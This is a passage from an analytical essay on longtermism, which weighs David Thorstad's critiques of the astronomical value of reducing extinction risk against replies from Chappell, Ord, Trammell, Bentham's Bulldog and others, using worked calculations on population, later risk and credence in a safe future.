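The two agree that if the average risk has to be one in a million per century and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, then a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk at all to compensate. Each generation would suffer only a tiny share of the loss from extinction, and none could punish a later one for being reckless. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes a constitution for humanity that would commit every generation to a diminishing share of a fixed budget of risk.

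### The dangers that remain

Preventing one catastrophe is worth less if another is likely to follow. Thorstad's main example of an estimate that ignores this is Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. They price a century of better health systems around the world at $250 billion, extrapolating from World Bank figures. The World Bank expected such improvements to prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume a cut of only 1% in the risk of extinction from disease, because anyone who wanted to kill everybody would presumably design a pathogen to defeat medical countermeasures. They put the loss from extinction at 10^16 years of life, which is ten billion people for about a million years, roughly the lifespan of a mammalian species. The cost of saving a year of life is then

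C/(N × L × R),

where C is the $250 billion, N the expected number of extinctions from disease in a century, L the 10^16 years of life, and R the 1% reduction.

"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" estimates the risk of human extinction from biological threats in three ways. The first uses median estimates from a 2008 Oxford conference, which put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.05% for a natural pandemic and 2% for an engineered one. The second multiplies the chance that research on dangerous pathogens causes a pandemic by a one in 10,000 chance that such a pandemic ends humanity, a figure described there as "somewhat arbitrary". The third extrapolates from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks, in which a few extreme events account for most of the deaths.

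Thorstad keeps these inputs but adds a constant total risk r from all sources. A century with ten billion people contains 10^12 years of life, so in this model preventing extinction this century saves an average of 10^12/r years. That is 5 × 10^12 years if the total risk is 20% and 10^14 if it is 1%, instead of 10^16. The cost of saving each year of life therefore rises 2,000-fold or 100-fold, respectively.

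| Basis for the estimate of N | Original cost per year of life | With a total risk of 20% per century | With a total risk of 1% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | $0.13 to $5 | $250 to $10,000 | $25 to $500 |
| Laboratory research | $31 to $1,600 | $62,500 to $3.1 million | $3,100 to $156,000 |
| Past wars and attacks | $18 to $50 | $36,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

(Thorstad's upper costs in the survey row are a tenth of these, because he copied the lowest estimate as 0.5% instead of 0.05%. His lowest cost at a total risk of 1% is $13, which would require a biological risk larger than the total.)

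He also calculates the cost if the programme lowers biological risk by 1% in every century. If the total risk is 20%, the costs are 400 times the original ones, and at 1% most hardly change. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie costed only one century of protection, so the figures in the table fit their programme better.

Thorstad compares these costs with about $100 per year of life for the best global health charities. Only the most favourable estimates in the survey row, at a total risk of 1%, are still lower than that. Rich countries usually consider health spending reasonable at under $100,000 per year of life, and most of the programme's range is still below that threshold. The correction therefore weakens the claim that biosecurity beats every alternative much more than the claim that it is worth paying for. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had already tried a harsher test, discounting future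 benefits by 5% a year. With that discount, the survey estimates gave $1,300 to $52,000 per year of life, and the other two methods gave at least $190,000.

Ord accepts that if the risk stays high, the benefits fall from "overwhelming" to "large" and begin to approach the value of protecting people already alive. He thinks assuming permanently high risk is more contentious than assuming a typical species lifespan. He is more interested in an objection Thorstad makes in a footnote, that N and L are not independent. A world where extinction is likely also has a shorter expected future, so multiplying the average of N by the average of L gives too high a result.

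Suppose, for example, that two possibilities are equally likely. In one, the risk from disease is 2% per century and the future holds 10^13 years of life. In the other, the risk is 0.0002% and the future holds 2 × 10^16 years. Averaging the expected losses in the two worlds gives 1.2 × 10^11 years. Multiplying the average risk (about 1%) by the average future (about 10^16 years) gives about 10^14 years, which is over 800 times larger. The gap would shrink or disappear under the time of perils hypothesis, in which the same world has a dangerous century and then a long, safe future.

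### Will people fill the room available?

Thorstad applies the same correction to the totals for future lives. At a constant risk of 20% per century, MacAskill's estimate of 5 × 10^16 lives falls to 4 × 10^10. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 10^36 lives across the Milky Way falls to 4 × 10^25, on the generous assumption that the galaxy is full from the start. The total can therefore be astronomical even with a high risk if each century contains enough people, which depends on how many children people have.

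Demographers expect fewer future lives than most of these calculations require. Because slightly more boys than girls are born and a few children die young, a population needs a little over two births per woman to replace itself. Geruso and Spears (2023), in *With a Whimper*, report that two thirds of people live in countries below that level. They follow the United Nations projection to 2100 and then assume that every country converges on 1.66 births per woman, the American rate in 2020. Each generation would then be about four fifths the size of the one before, and the number of births would halve roughly every hundred years. Annual births would fall from about 140 million in 2022 to 20 million by 2350, as few as in the ninth century.

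On this path, fewer than 30 billion more people will be born, compared with 120 billion so far. MacAskill would need three stick figures to represent them instead of five million. The exact birth rate matters little, since South America's 1.8 also gives three figures and South Korea's 1.0 gives two. With 30 billion future lives, cutting extinction risk by one in a million saves 30,000 lives in expectation, compared with ten billion on Bostrom's cautious estimate.

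Geruso and Spears call it "silly" to extrapolate the population decline indefinitely, but they worry that a population of a few million could be wiped out by a disaster that a larger one would survive. They see depopulation as a danger that longtermists should study, whereas Thorstad uses the same projection as a reason to think there are fewer future lives to protect.

Geruso and Spears cite a forecast by the demographers Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková that gives a 90% chance of fertility staying below replacement until 2300. Chappell (2025) quotes Geruso and Spears's finding that, in the 26 countries where lifetime births have fallen below 1.9 per woman, they have never returned above replacement. That record is consistent, but it covers a few decades in countries that share much of their culture and technology, while the estimates it is supposed to correct cover a million years or more.

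Thorstad doubts that groups with many children will make up a growing share of the population until the total rises again. He argues that fertility is falling even in those groups, that children only partly inherit their parents' preferences about family size, and that the process would take centuries, during which those preferences could change. Others hope that technology will raise birth rates by making it easier to raise children, but Thorstad observes that birth rates fell even as washing machines, disposable nappies and much shorter working hours made it easier.

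In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) doesn't dispute the low population projections, and also doubts that our descendants will use the resources of space to create as many happy minds as possible. But the blogger argues that if there is a 1% chance that they will, the low projections reduce the expected number of future lives by only two orders of magnitude, which makes little difference when the starting estimate is 10^52. Ord similarly considers a region's capacity a rough but defensible guide to its long-run population, and a better one than extrapolating present trends for millions of years. He doubts that adding a scenario of permanent collapse would change the expected value much.

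This is correct as a point about averages. If we give a 90% chance to 30 billion future lives and a 10% chance to Greaves and MacAskill's restricted total of 10^14, the expected number is still about 10^13. The average would fall close to 30 billion only if we were nearly certain of the low projection, and no demographer can be that certain about population in the year 10,000.

The reply works less well for the smaller totals. On the restricted estimate, $100 spent on biosecurity already saves slightly fewer lives than $100 spent on bednets, so losing another factor of ten matters a great deal. Bentham's Bulldog allows that someone who starts from a total like 10^20 might have reason to change their mind, but thinks such totals are far too low. Thorstad's corrections also sometimes remove more than a few orders of magnitude. A constant risk of 20% removes more than ten from the Milky Way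 figure, and the reduction falls to "a few" only if one gives some credence to a future in which the risk is close to zero.

Thorstad acknowledges another weakness in his correction, which is that digital minds designed to value expansion would be far more likely than human families to fill the available space. The 10^52 figure consists mainly of digital minds, so human birth rates are a poor guide to whether it is realistic.

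Population growth matters even under optimistic assumptions about space settlement. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compares a sure gain of 10,000 healthy years of life with a small increase in the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years, after which it spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. Protecting humanity is better if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad objects that settlers move on only when their new home becomes crowded. He allows a thousand years for that and five light years between stars, which makes the expansion twenty times slower. The number of stars reached by a given date depends on the cube of the speed, so it falls by a factor of about 8,000, and protecting humanity is then better only if the risk is below about 0.15% per century. The two assumptions about speed are equally speculative, but the difference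 between them shows how much these totals depend on population growth, which most authors don't mention.

### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Parfit's verdict on the war that kills 99% of people holds only if the survivors recover. Alexandrie and Eden examine that premise in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023), which became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025. They grant the total view and the claim that most lives lie in the far future, then ask whether preventing extinction is the best way to increase the number of lives.

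They imagine policymakers who care only about people now alive and who spread a fixed budget over possible disasters. Such policymakers will spend on each disaster until the last dollar saves the same expected number of current lives everywhere, because otherwise they could save more by moving money. A philanthropist who cares about all generations then adds a little. Since a current life costs the same to save in every case, the options differ only in how much of the future is saved along with it. Alexandrie and Eden measure this by the long-term value ratio:

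(share of all current and future lives lost) / (share of current lives lost).

Disasters can be compared by the share of future lives lost divided by the share of present people killed. Extinction destroys 100% of both, so its ratio is 1. If a disaster kills 10% of people and the population soon recovers, the ratio is close to 0. If the population stays 10% smaller forever, the ratio is 1, and if the loss grows to 20%, the ratio is 2. Preventing extinction is therefore the best option only if populations recover, at least in part, from every other disaster.

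Whether they do depends on what determines fertility. Social norms about family size may determine it, with economic conditions hardly mattering. Survivors of a disaster that killed half the population would then have as many children as they would have had anyway, and the population would remain at half the size it would otherwise have been until the norms changed. In that case, the ratio is 1 for a disaster of any size.

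The second model goes back to Thomas Malthus, who thought that natural resources limit population. After a disaster, each survivor has more land and a higher income, so people have more children until the population reaches the limit again. This is the only one of the three models that clearly supports recovery. It also implies that increasing resources would permanently increase the population. Preventing the permanent loss of farmland would have a ratio of 1. Faster expansion into space might too, since each year of delay puts another 2 × 10^-8 per cent of the reachable universe out of reach. Alexandrie and Eden acknowledge, however, that earlier authors generally found preventing extinction much more cost-effective than faster expansion.

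The third model, by the economists Gary Becker and Robert Barro, is the standard one for modern fertility. Parents value both their own consumption and their children, and no fixed stock of resources limits the population. A disaster that kills workers but spares machines raises wages. Higher wages make children more affordable, but parents also lose more pay when they take time off work to raise them. With standard parameter values, Alexandrie and Eden find that the first effect is stronger when a disaster kills less than about 13% of people, so the population partly recovers. Above 13%, the second effect is stronger, and the eventual loss is proportionally larger than the initial one. The ratio of eventual to initial loss is highest for disasters that kill about 35%. They caution that this result shows only that such cases could exist.

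A firmer result concerns disasters that destroy people and capital together. Suppose a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half of all factories, houses and equipment. If production has constant returns to scale, so that half the workers with half the machines produce half as much, then wages and wealth per person stay the same. Parents therefore make the same choices as before, and the population stays permanently at half what it would have been. In the Malthusian model, this holds only if the war also ruins half the natural resources. The result reverses Parfit's verdict. If a war that kills 99% of people leaves the population at 1% of its former path for all time, then the difference between peace and that war is 99 times the difference between that war and extinction, even counting every future generation.

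Alexandrie and Eden use a deliberately stylised example to show that one could buy such a permanent effect. A charity saves a life with bednets for $5,000 and also gives the community one person's share of the world's capital. They estimate that capital earns about $4,000 per person a year, at a gross return of 10%, so the share is worth $40,000. Each life therefore costs $45,000 in total, and $100 saves 0.0022 of a life. With eight billion people alive, this permanently increases the population by a fraction of 0.0022/(8 × 10^9). Multiplying that fraction by Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10^24 future lives gives 2.75 × 10^11 extra lives, over a thousand times more than the 200 million they calculated for biosecurity.

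Alexandrie and Eden say that nobody should take this number literally. It implies that saving one person today adds 125 trillion people to the future, but a total of 10^24 is plausible only if humanity or its digital successors fill a large part of space. The available energy and matter would probably limit the population in such a future. This is the Malthusian case, in which one extra person today makes no lasting difference. Alexandrie and Eden mention in a footnote that Malthusian futures might account for most of the expected value even if they are unlikely, because they contain so many of the lives.

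Even fairly slow growth would be enough for recovery. If 80 million survivors increased by 0.1% a year, they would number eight billion after 4,600 years, less than half a per cent of a million-year future. If something eventually caps the population, the disaster then reduces the number of lives only during those 4,600 years. The loss is permanent only if nothing ever caps the population or the survivors never grow towards the cap. Alexandrie and Eden think their challenge is strongest if fertility stays low or the risk of extinction is high, because in both cases humanity is unlikely to reach its limits.

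The assumption about policymakers is also questionable. Millett and Snyder-Beattie suspect that governments neglect unlikely but extreme disasters. If so, a dollar spent on preventing extinction may save more current lives than a dollar spent elsewhere, and the ratio alone understates its value. Real budgets also don't fully separate the two kinds of spending, since the same health systems protect against both ordinary outbreaks and the worst ones.

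Alexandrie and Eden's argument, even if correct, does not make reducing extinction risk less valuable than its advocates claim. They dispute only that its value is unique, whereas a projection of 30 billion future births reduces that value. Someone who accepted both the 10^24 future lives and the permanent effects would have to choose between an asteroid survey and a malaria programme with capital grants by comparing their costs and effectiveness, because the same number of future lives would multiply the benefits of both.

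## Is a small chance of a vast future enough?

Each of Thorstad's corrections lowers the expected number of future lives by replacing a favourable assumption about the future with a less favourable one. Defenders of the astronomical value thesis reply that nobody knows which assumptions are right, so an estimate should average over every model of the future that deserves some credence (the probability a person gives to a claim). One model with a vast future can account for most of that average even if it is very probably false.

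Chappell (2025) gives a general version of this reply in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*. He starts from a point that Toby Ord and two colleagues made in 2010. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth. If there is a one in a thousand chance that their argument contains a serious mistake, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does, the overall risk is about one in a million, nearly all of it from the possible mistake. Chappell applies the same reasoning to calculations that make the future look unimportant. He argues that "even just a 1% chance of extremely high stakes" makes the stakes high in expectation, almost regardless of what the models with the other 99% imply.

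### What a 1% credence does to the average

Suppose every century after this one carries the same risk of extinction, q, so that surviving this century is worth v/q on the simple model. Now give 99% credence to a later risk of 1% per century and 1% credence to a later risk of one in a million. The expected value of surviving this century is

0.99 × 100v + 0.01 × 1,000,000v = 99v + 10,000v ≈ 10,100v.

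About 99% of the total comes from the safe model, which has only 1% credence. Using only the likelier model would give 100v. Averaging the two risks before calculating gives almost the same wrong answer, because the average risk is 0.99% and v/0.0099 is 101v. The safe model contributes more than the likelier one as long as its credence is above about one in 10,000.

Chappell suspects this explains some disagreements among longtermists. Greaves and Tarsney have the impression that some longtermists think the best far-future projects are at most ten times as good as the best near-term ones, while others think they are at least 10,000 times as good. Chappell wonders whether many of the low estimates come from people using their best-guess model instead of averaging over all the models they find credible.

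He allows one exception, which is that a vast good future may have a counterpart that is just as large and just as bad. If such a future had a 0.9% chance in the example, the total would fall from 10,100v to about 1,100v, and if the bad future were more likely than the good one, the total would be negative. Chappell told a reader in December 2025 that his claim concerns what the 1% chance contributes by itself, and that other possibilities might outweigh it.

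The argument also applies to more than extinction. Chappell uses it to defend several other ways of improving the far future, including faster economic growth and the permanent increases in population that Alexandrie and Eden describe. Their stylised grant of bednets and capital added 2.75 × 10^11 lives per $100, so at 1% credence it would still add 2.75 billion in expectation, compared with 200 million for biosecurity on Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate. But the larger figure assumes both that there will be 10^24 future lives and that nothing will ever limit the population. These assumptions are hard to reconcile, so someone with a 1% credence in each should have a lower credence in both being true.

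### Why the lowest rate governs the distant future

Economists met the same arithmetic when valuing benefits that arrive centuries from now. They usually reduce such benefits by a fixed percentage, called the discount rate, for each year of delay. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) asked what to do when nobody knows the right rate. If it is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, a million dollars due in 200 years has an expected value today of about $68,000, the average of about $135,000 at 1% and 83 cents at 7%. Discounting at the average rate of 4% gives only $335.

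Weitzman's main insight is that one should average the discount factors (the fractions by which the benefit shrinks) and not the rates. If scenario j has probability pⱼ and a constant rate rⱼ, the average factor after t years is

A(t) = Σ pⱼ × e^(−rⱼt).

A(t) shrinks at a weighted average of the rates, with each rate weighted by its share of A(t). Scenarios with high rates shrink fastest, so they lose weight over time and the average approaches the lowest rate. In the example, the single rate that gives the right answer over 200 years is already down to about 1.35%. According to Freeman, Groom and Pizer, Britain and France have adopted schedules of declining rates for official use.

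A constant risk of extinction shrinks the expected future just as a discount rate does. In his comment on *The discount rate is not zero*, Carl Shulman used Weitzman's result against the claim that humanity can expect only a few thousand more years. Models with a high risk drop out after a while. What remains is a fixed penalty for the improbability of the safe model, and it doesn't compound from century to century. The two models from the earlier example show the pattern:

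| Later centuries survived | Probability if the risk is certainly 1% | Probability with 1% credence in the safe model | Risk in the next century, given survival so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 37% | 0.97% |
| 500 | 0.66% | 1.6% | 0.39% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 1.0% | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | about 10^-44 | 0.99% | 0.0001% |

After 1,000 centuries the probability of survival has almost stopped falling, because nearly all the worlds that still contain people are safe ones.

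Some economists have criticized Weitzman's conclusion. In 2004 Christian Gollier pointed out that if we compare projects by their expected value at the end of the period instead of today, the highest rate applies to the distant future. Most participants in the debate that followed still accept something like Weitzman's conclusion, though they disagree about why it is true. The puzzle doesn't affect Shulman's argument, because by the ordinary rules of probability, humanity's chance of surviving to a given date is the average of its chances under each model, weighted by our credence in that model.

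A more important condition is that the uncertainty must be about a lasting level of risk. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) derives lower long-run rates from two centuries of American interest rates, on the assumption that rates are highly correlated over time. Suppose instead that the risk were redrawn each century, with a 99% chance of 1% and a 1% chance of one in a million. Low-risk centuries would then be scattered among high-risk ones, and surviving this century would be worth 101v, not 10,100v. Shulman's proposals meet the condition, since he expects civilisation to settle into a stable state and stay there.

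Even Shulman thinks that we may be living in a computer simulation that its operators could shut down, and that this is a good reason not to call the future 50 orders of magnitude more important than the present. Here too, the effect depends on the form of the uncertainty. If we think there is a 1% chance that this danger exists, it removes at most about 1% of the expected value. But if we were certain of a one-in-a-million risk every year, humanity could expect only about a million more years.

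### Danger now and safety later

The figure of 10,100v is the value of surviving this century. The value of a measure that makes survival more likely also depends on how much risk it can remove, which many statements of the argument leave out. If the risk is unknown but the same in every century from this one on, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v whatever the risk is, and the model given a 1% probability contributes exactly 1% of the gain.

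The argument succeeds only if present risk and later risk can come apart. Keeping the same credences in the two later risks, cutting this century's risk by a tenth has the following values:

| Risk this century | Value of the cut | Share from the safe model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in both models | 202v | 99% |
| 20% in the dangerous model, 1% in the safe one | 12v | 83% |
| The same as the later risk in each model | 0.1v | 1% |

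The argument therefore requires 1% credence in the time of perils hypothesis, which says that humanity is in danger now but will be safe later. A person who thinks humanity might be very safe in the future, but only if it is already safe now, can't use the argument.

In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall gives a reason to take seriously the combination of danger now and lasting safety later. Some of the suspected dangers may not exist. If superintelligent AI is impossible, it will never kill anyone, and if it is possible, it may be a transition risk that humanity survives. Rendall gives lasting safety a 5% or 10% chance, so he thinks longtermists don't need to appeal to tiny probabilities. However, only the second case gives people a danger to reduce, because if superintelligent AI is impossible, the present is safer too.

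### How confident must one be in a safe future?

Beckstead thinks it overconfident to be nearly certain that humanity will not last a billion years. Toby Crisford, commenting on Chappell's post, argued that the charge of overconfidence applies equally to the other side. If one person gives the time of perils hypothesis a probability of 10% and another gives it 10^-20, the second sounds wildly overconfident. But if both then estimate the chance that humanity dies out in the 50th century, assuming it gets that far, the second can say one in a thousand, while the first has to give a minuscule figure, because a long future requires nearly every century to be very safe.

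Chappell suggested that the first person could also say one in a thousand and have the risk halve every century after that. Crisford replied that the risk in the 100th century would then be about 10^-18, which is hardly a more modest claim. He soon withdrew the objection because he realised that the risk need not fall so fast. If the risk in the Nth century is about 1/N, the expected length of the future is infinite, and one never has to claim more safety than past survival would suggest.

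Crisford's mathematics is right, but the sum grows very slowly. If the risk is 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, the chance of surviving N centuries is 1/(N + 1). Humanity can then expect to survive for only about 16 centuries of the next billion years. If the risk is instead 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on, it can expect about 3,600. Cutting the first century's risk by a tenth is worth about 1.6v in the first case and 360v in the second. So modest assumptions about falling risk allow a very valuable future, but they don't guarantee one unless later centuries are worth far more than this one.

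### Trammell and the asteroid case

In May 2025, five months before Chappell's post, Mathers (2025) asked in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* whether any leading longtermist had answered Thorstad. The economist Philip Trammell replied that, as far as he could see, every important argument Thorstad makes on the subject was "refuted pretty unambiguously before it was written." Trammell's main example does not use a small credence in a vast future.

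In *The Scope of Longtermism*, Thorstad argues that far-future effects matter most in only a few decisions, because most effects fade quickly, others are so hard to predict that their possible benefits and harms cancel out, and people may be unaware of the actions that would matter. Thorstad accepts that the Spaceguard Survey, an American programme to find dangerous asteroids, was an exception. Trammell thinks this concession defeats the argument, because anyone with a dollar to donate can give it to asteroid monitoring. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, that dollar would do over twice as much good in the long term as a dollar given to the best global health charity would do in the short term. Every decision about where to donate therefore falls within the scope of longtermism.

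Karthik Tadepalli objected that longtermists spend most of their money on AI, so a defence based on asteroids doesn't justify that spending. Trammell replied that he wasn't defending AI work or longtermism, only saying that an existing paper had already answered Thorstad's argument. Another participant suggested that asteroid monitoring may already have enough money, and that it will achieve little if AI is likely to kill everyone within a few decades. Trammell found both objections reasonable but said Thorstad had not made them.

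Trammell has a point about *The Scope of Longtermism*, but his example doesn't answer the argument about later risk. We can estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth much better than we can estimate the danger from AI, but the value of preventing an impact still depends on how many people would live afterwards. With ten billion lives per century and a constant total risk of 20% per century, survival is worth 5 × 10^10 lives, 1/2,000 of Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10^14. A two-to-one advantage would disappear after a reduction that large. The case for asteroid monitoring therefore also depends on giving some probability to a much safer future.

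### The naming game

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, answers the model-uncertainty defence. He has argued that claims such as the time of perils hypothesis are implausible and that nobody has offered enough evidence for them. As he sees it, his opponents often dispute neither point. They assign the claim a probability such as 1%, observe that this is enough for their conclusion, and offer no further argument. He calls this move the nontrivial probability gambit and names Chappell and Bentham's Bulldog as people who use it.

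Thorstad's first objection is that anyone can invent a scenario with a small chance of enormous value or harm. Pascal's Wager holds that we should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite reward outweighs everything else. The traditional reply is that there might equally be a god who punishes believers. Naming more gods can't settle the matter, so we have to ask how likely each one is. Thorstad invents a "time of carols", in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and a dictator named Carol who tortures all living beings for a very long time. Both would make the future enormously bad, but nobody should base a decision on them.

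This complaint is stronger against some defences than others. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog suggests a one in a trillion chance that future technology will double the number of happy minds with each fixed addition of energy. There would then be so many minds that even this tiny chance would dominate the calculation. But it is just as easy to suggest a one in a trillion chance that the same technology will multiply miserable minds, and Bentham's Bulldog offers no evidence favouring the happy version.

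The same post contains a more moderate calculation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10% chance that humanity, once saved from one catastrophe, avoids the others until it achieves it. Preventing the catastrophe is then worth a hundredth of what it would be if safety were certain to follow. The probability of reaching a vast future would have to fall as fast as the future's size grows to cancel its value, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks any doubt that it falls that fast is enough to restore a large expected value. The conclusion is correct if the doubt amounts to a few per cent, but Thorstad disputes the size of the doubt.

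### How improbable is the time of perils?

Thorstad thinks specific claims about the distant future normally deserve very low probabilities. The probabilities of mutually exclusive claims can't add up to more than 1, so at most a hundred of them can have a probability of 1% or more. He would give the time of carols a probability below 10^-100. He argues that the versions of the time of perils hypothesis that produce very high values combine four claims: existential risk this century is startlingly high, perhaps 10–20%; it will drop within a few centuries; it will drop by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000; and it will then stay low, without exception, for a million or a billion years. Most estimates also assume large populations and few bad outcomes. Thorstad doesn't find it obvious that the combination deserves a probability of 1%, or even 10^-5 or 10^-15.

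He is right that the probabilities multiply, but the product need not be tiny. If each of the four claims has a one in three chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 1.2%. The average chance per claim would have to be under 6% for the product to reach 10^-5, and about 0.02% for it to reach 10^-15. The claims also make one another more likely. If something like Shulman's permanent treaties came into force, the risk would fall a long way and stay low, so the last two claims would tend to be true together.

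The comparison with the carols is also misleading for another reason. The number of rival hypotheses depends on how finely we divide the possibilities, but an expected value depends on the total probability of all the futures in which the danger passes, through such things as a world government, self-sufficient colonies or aligned AI. The time of carols is one very specific scenario that nobody has any reason to bring about, whereas most people want to avoid dying in a catastrophe and so have a reason to end the danger.

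### Spending orders of magnitude

Thorstad also argues that several objections can together defeat longtermism even if none does so alone. He is writing a book, *Beyond longtermism*, around this strategy, which he calls "shedding zeroes". Each objection can remove a few orders of magnitude from the value of longtermist projects, until none of their advantage is left. In a podcast interview quoted under Mathers's post, he said that audiences respond to each of his papers by telling him they can accept his point about population, or about later risk, and still be longtermists. He thinks each reply may work in isolation, but doubts that longtermists can make all of these concessions together and keep their view.

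A few small probabilities can cancel a very large advantage. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, $100 spent on biosecurity saves 200 million lives and $100 spent on bednets saves 0.025, a ratio of eight billion to one. If the advantage depended on five independent claims, each with a probability of 1%, the ratio would fall to 0.8 to one and bednets would be slightly better. On the low estimate, the ratio is 8,000 to one, and two such claims would reduce it to 0.8 to one.

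However, some of these discounts would count the same doubt twice. Greaves and MacAskill's 10^24 is already an average that gives little weight to space settlement and digital minds, so it shouldn't be reduced again because those outcomes are unlikely. The claims are also not independent. If aligned AI made humanity safe, it would probably also make large digital populations possible. Suppose lasting safety has a probability of 1%, and a vast population has a probability of 50% given lasting safety. Together these reduce the value 200-fold, whereas two independent 1% chances would reduce it 10,000-fold.

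Thorstad adds that longtermists also appeal to small probabilities when they are unsure about ethics, such as whether duties to particular people limit what we should do for the future. In this context, Greaves and MacAskill argue that people ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor and no serious moral constraint stands in the way. This argument requires far-future projects to be much better than the alternatives. If a project's advantage shrank from a factor of eight billion to a factor of two, it would still have the higher expected value, but it would no longer support a demanding duty.

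### Who has to argue first?

In the comments under Thorstad's post, Chappell complained that it misrepresents him. He said he had not tried to persuade anyone who thinks the probability is negligible. The 1% was an illustration, and his point was that showing that a hypothesis is improbable doesn't show that the expected stakes are low. He also said that he had already made an exception for futures that reverse the stakes, which covers the many-gods objection, and that he finds the time of carols far less credible than the time of perils.

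Chappell is right about the logic. In the 2022 version of his paper, Thorstad says that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false and concludes that pessimism may count against the overwhelming importance of reducing existential risk. But a hypothesis with a 5% probability is also probably false, and it could still contribute most of the expected value. Thorstad replies that academic readers already know that uncertainty matters, and that he leaves out his own probabilities because his arguments do not establish a particular figure. His 2025 post adds the premise this argument needs, that the probability may be extremely low, but that is a much stronger claim and needs much more support.

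The rest of the dispute is about priors, the probabilities people start with before they consider the arguments. Thorstad thinks a strong claim has a trivial probability by default, and anyone who gives it a nontrivial one has to justify that. Chappell says that anyone who wants to rule out high stakes has to show that the most favourable scenario is vanishingly unlikely. He accepts that people may sincerely give that scenario a vanishingly low probability, as he does to the promises of "Pascalian muggers", strangers who offer astronomical rewards in exchange for your wallet. But he denies that either side's priors are correct by default.

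An expected value calculation has no neutral starting point, because leaving a scenario out gives it a probability of zero. An unsupported estimate is poor evidence, whether it is 1% or 10^-15. Defenders have also given reasons for their numbers. Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Mathers, pointed out that some people already want to create vast numbers of digital minds, while no group clearly opposes it, and he cited Shulman's reasons for expecting the risk to fall. These arguments are speculative, but they are the kind of direct argument Thorstad asks for.

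How much the disagreement matters depends on the size of the future in question. Greaves and MacAskill's biosecurity programme matches bednets if humanity, having survived this century, can expect about 1.4 × 10^14 further lives. If nearly all of those expected lives come from one safe scenario, we can work out how much credence it needs:

| Safe scenario | Future lives | Credence at which biosecurity matches bednets |
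|---|---|---|
| A million years on Earth | 10^14 | Not even certainty is enough |
| A billion years on Earth, with ten billion lives per century | 10^17 | 0.14% |
| Settlement of the Solar System | 10^27 | about 10^-13 |
| Settlement of the Milky Way | 10^36 | about 10^-22 |

If humanity stays on Earth but lasts a billion years, reducing extinction risk matches bednets only if the credence in lasting safety is at least about one in 700, so someone who considers only futures on Earth needs at least that much. Chappell's illustrative 1% is about seven times this threshold, while 10^-5 is too low. For the Solar System, 10^-5 is ample, but 10^-15 is too low. In the last row, even 10^-15 is more than enough, though many people doubt that one should act on probabilities that small. The comparison with bednets in the middle rows therefore depends on the disputed priors.

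### Could preventing extinction merely postpone it?

Vasco Grilo accepts that the future may have astronomical expected value but denies that reducing extinction risk captures that value. In his view, the easiest way to prevent extinction in 2025 is to postpone it to 2026. Such a measure would move probability from worlds where humanity dies out soon to worlds that are only slightly better, and would hardly change the chance of a vast future. In a comment on *The discount rate is not zero*, he imagines a population of ten billion facing a 10% risk of extinction over the next ten years and practically none after that. A measure that eliminates the ten-year risk could still be almost worthless, because it might delay extinction by only one second, which would add 317 years of human life in total.

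The answer comes from conditional expected value, the average value of the future given that humanity survives a certain period. Suppose a measure lowers this century's risk from 20% to 18% without changing the chances of what happens afterwards if humanity survives. The probability of surviving the century rises from 80% to 82%, so every future that begins with survival becomes 2.5% more likely, including the vast ones. For the chance of a vast future to stay the same, later risks would have to rise by just enough to cancel the gain. Grilo's example includes such a rise. He stipulates that there is practically no risk after ten years, but if a measure delays extinction until just after that, it creates a new risk.

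Grilo could reply that the people a measure saves are not in the same position as those who would have survived anyway. A twenty-year-old who recovers from appendicitis can expect to live about as long as anyone else of that age, while a terminally ill patient who recovers from an infection may gain only weeks. The gain from a measure is therefore d × U only if U is the expected value of the future in the cases where humanity survives because of the measure. If only one rescue in a hundred gives humanity the normal prospects of a surviving species, and extinction soon follows the others, the gain is about a hundredth of the usual estimate. To reduce a gain of 10,000v to v, all but one rescue in 10,000 would have to delay extinction only briefly.

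Grilo's remaining objection is empirical. He says that he knows of no model, as opposed to guesses, that shows how a fall in near-term risk changes the chance of reaching lasting safety. This is a fair criticism of estimates that assume the two move together, but the effect will differ from one intervention to another. Deflecting an asteroid removes that asteroid for good, without making the next one more likely to hit. Persuading a group with an engineered virus to wait a year leaves them with the virus, so humanity may gain only that year unless someone disarms them before it ends.

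## Can we assign probabilities to the far future at all?

Thorstad and Chappell disagree about how probable lasting safety is, but either 1% or 10^-15 can be used in an expected value calculation in the same way. A more radical objection is that the evidence doesn't support any particular probability. Philosophers call this deep uncertainty, and it can also mean that people are unable to list all the possible outcomes.

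This objection is different from saying that the probability is low. A low probability still gives a single expected value, which we can compare with that of buying bednets. Someone under deep uncertainty has many expected values and no grounds for choosing among them, so they can't conclude that reducing extinction risk is better or worse than buying bednets.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

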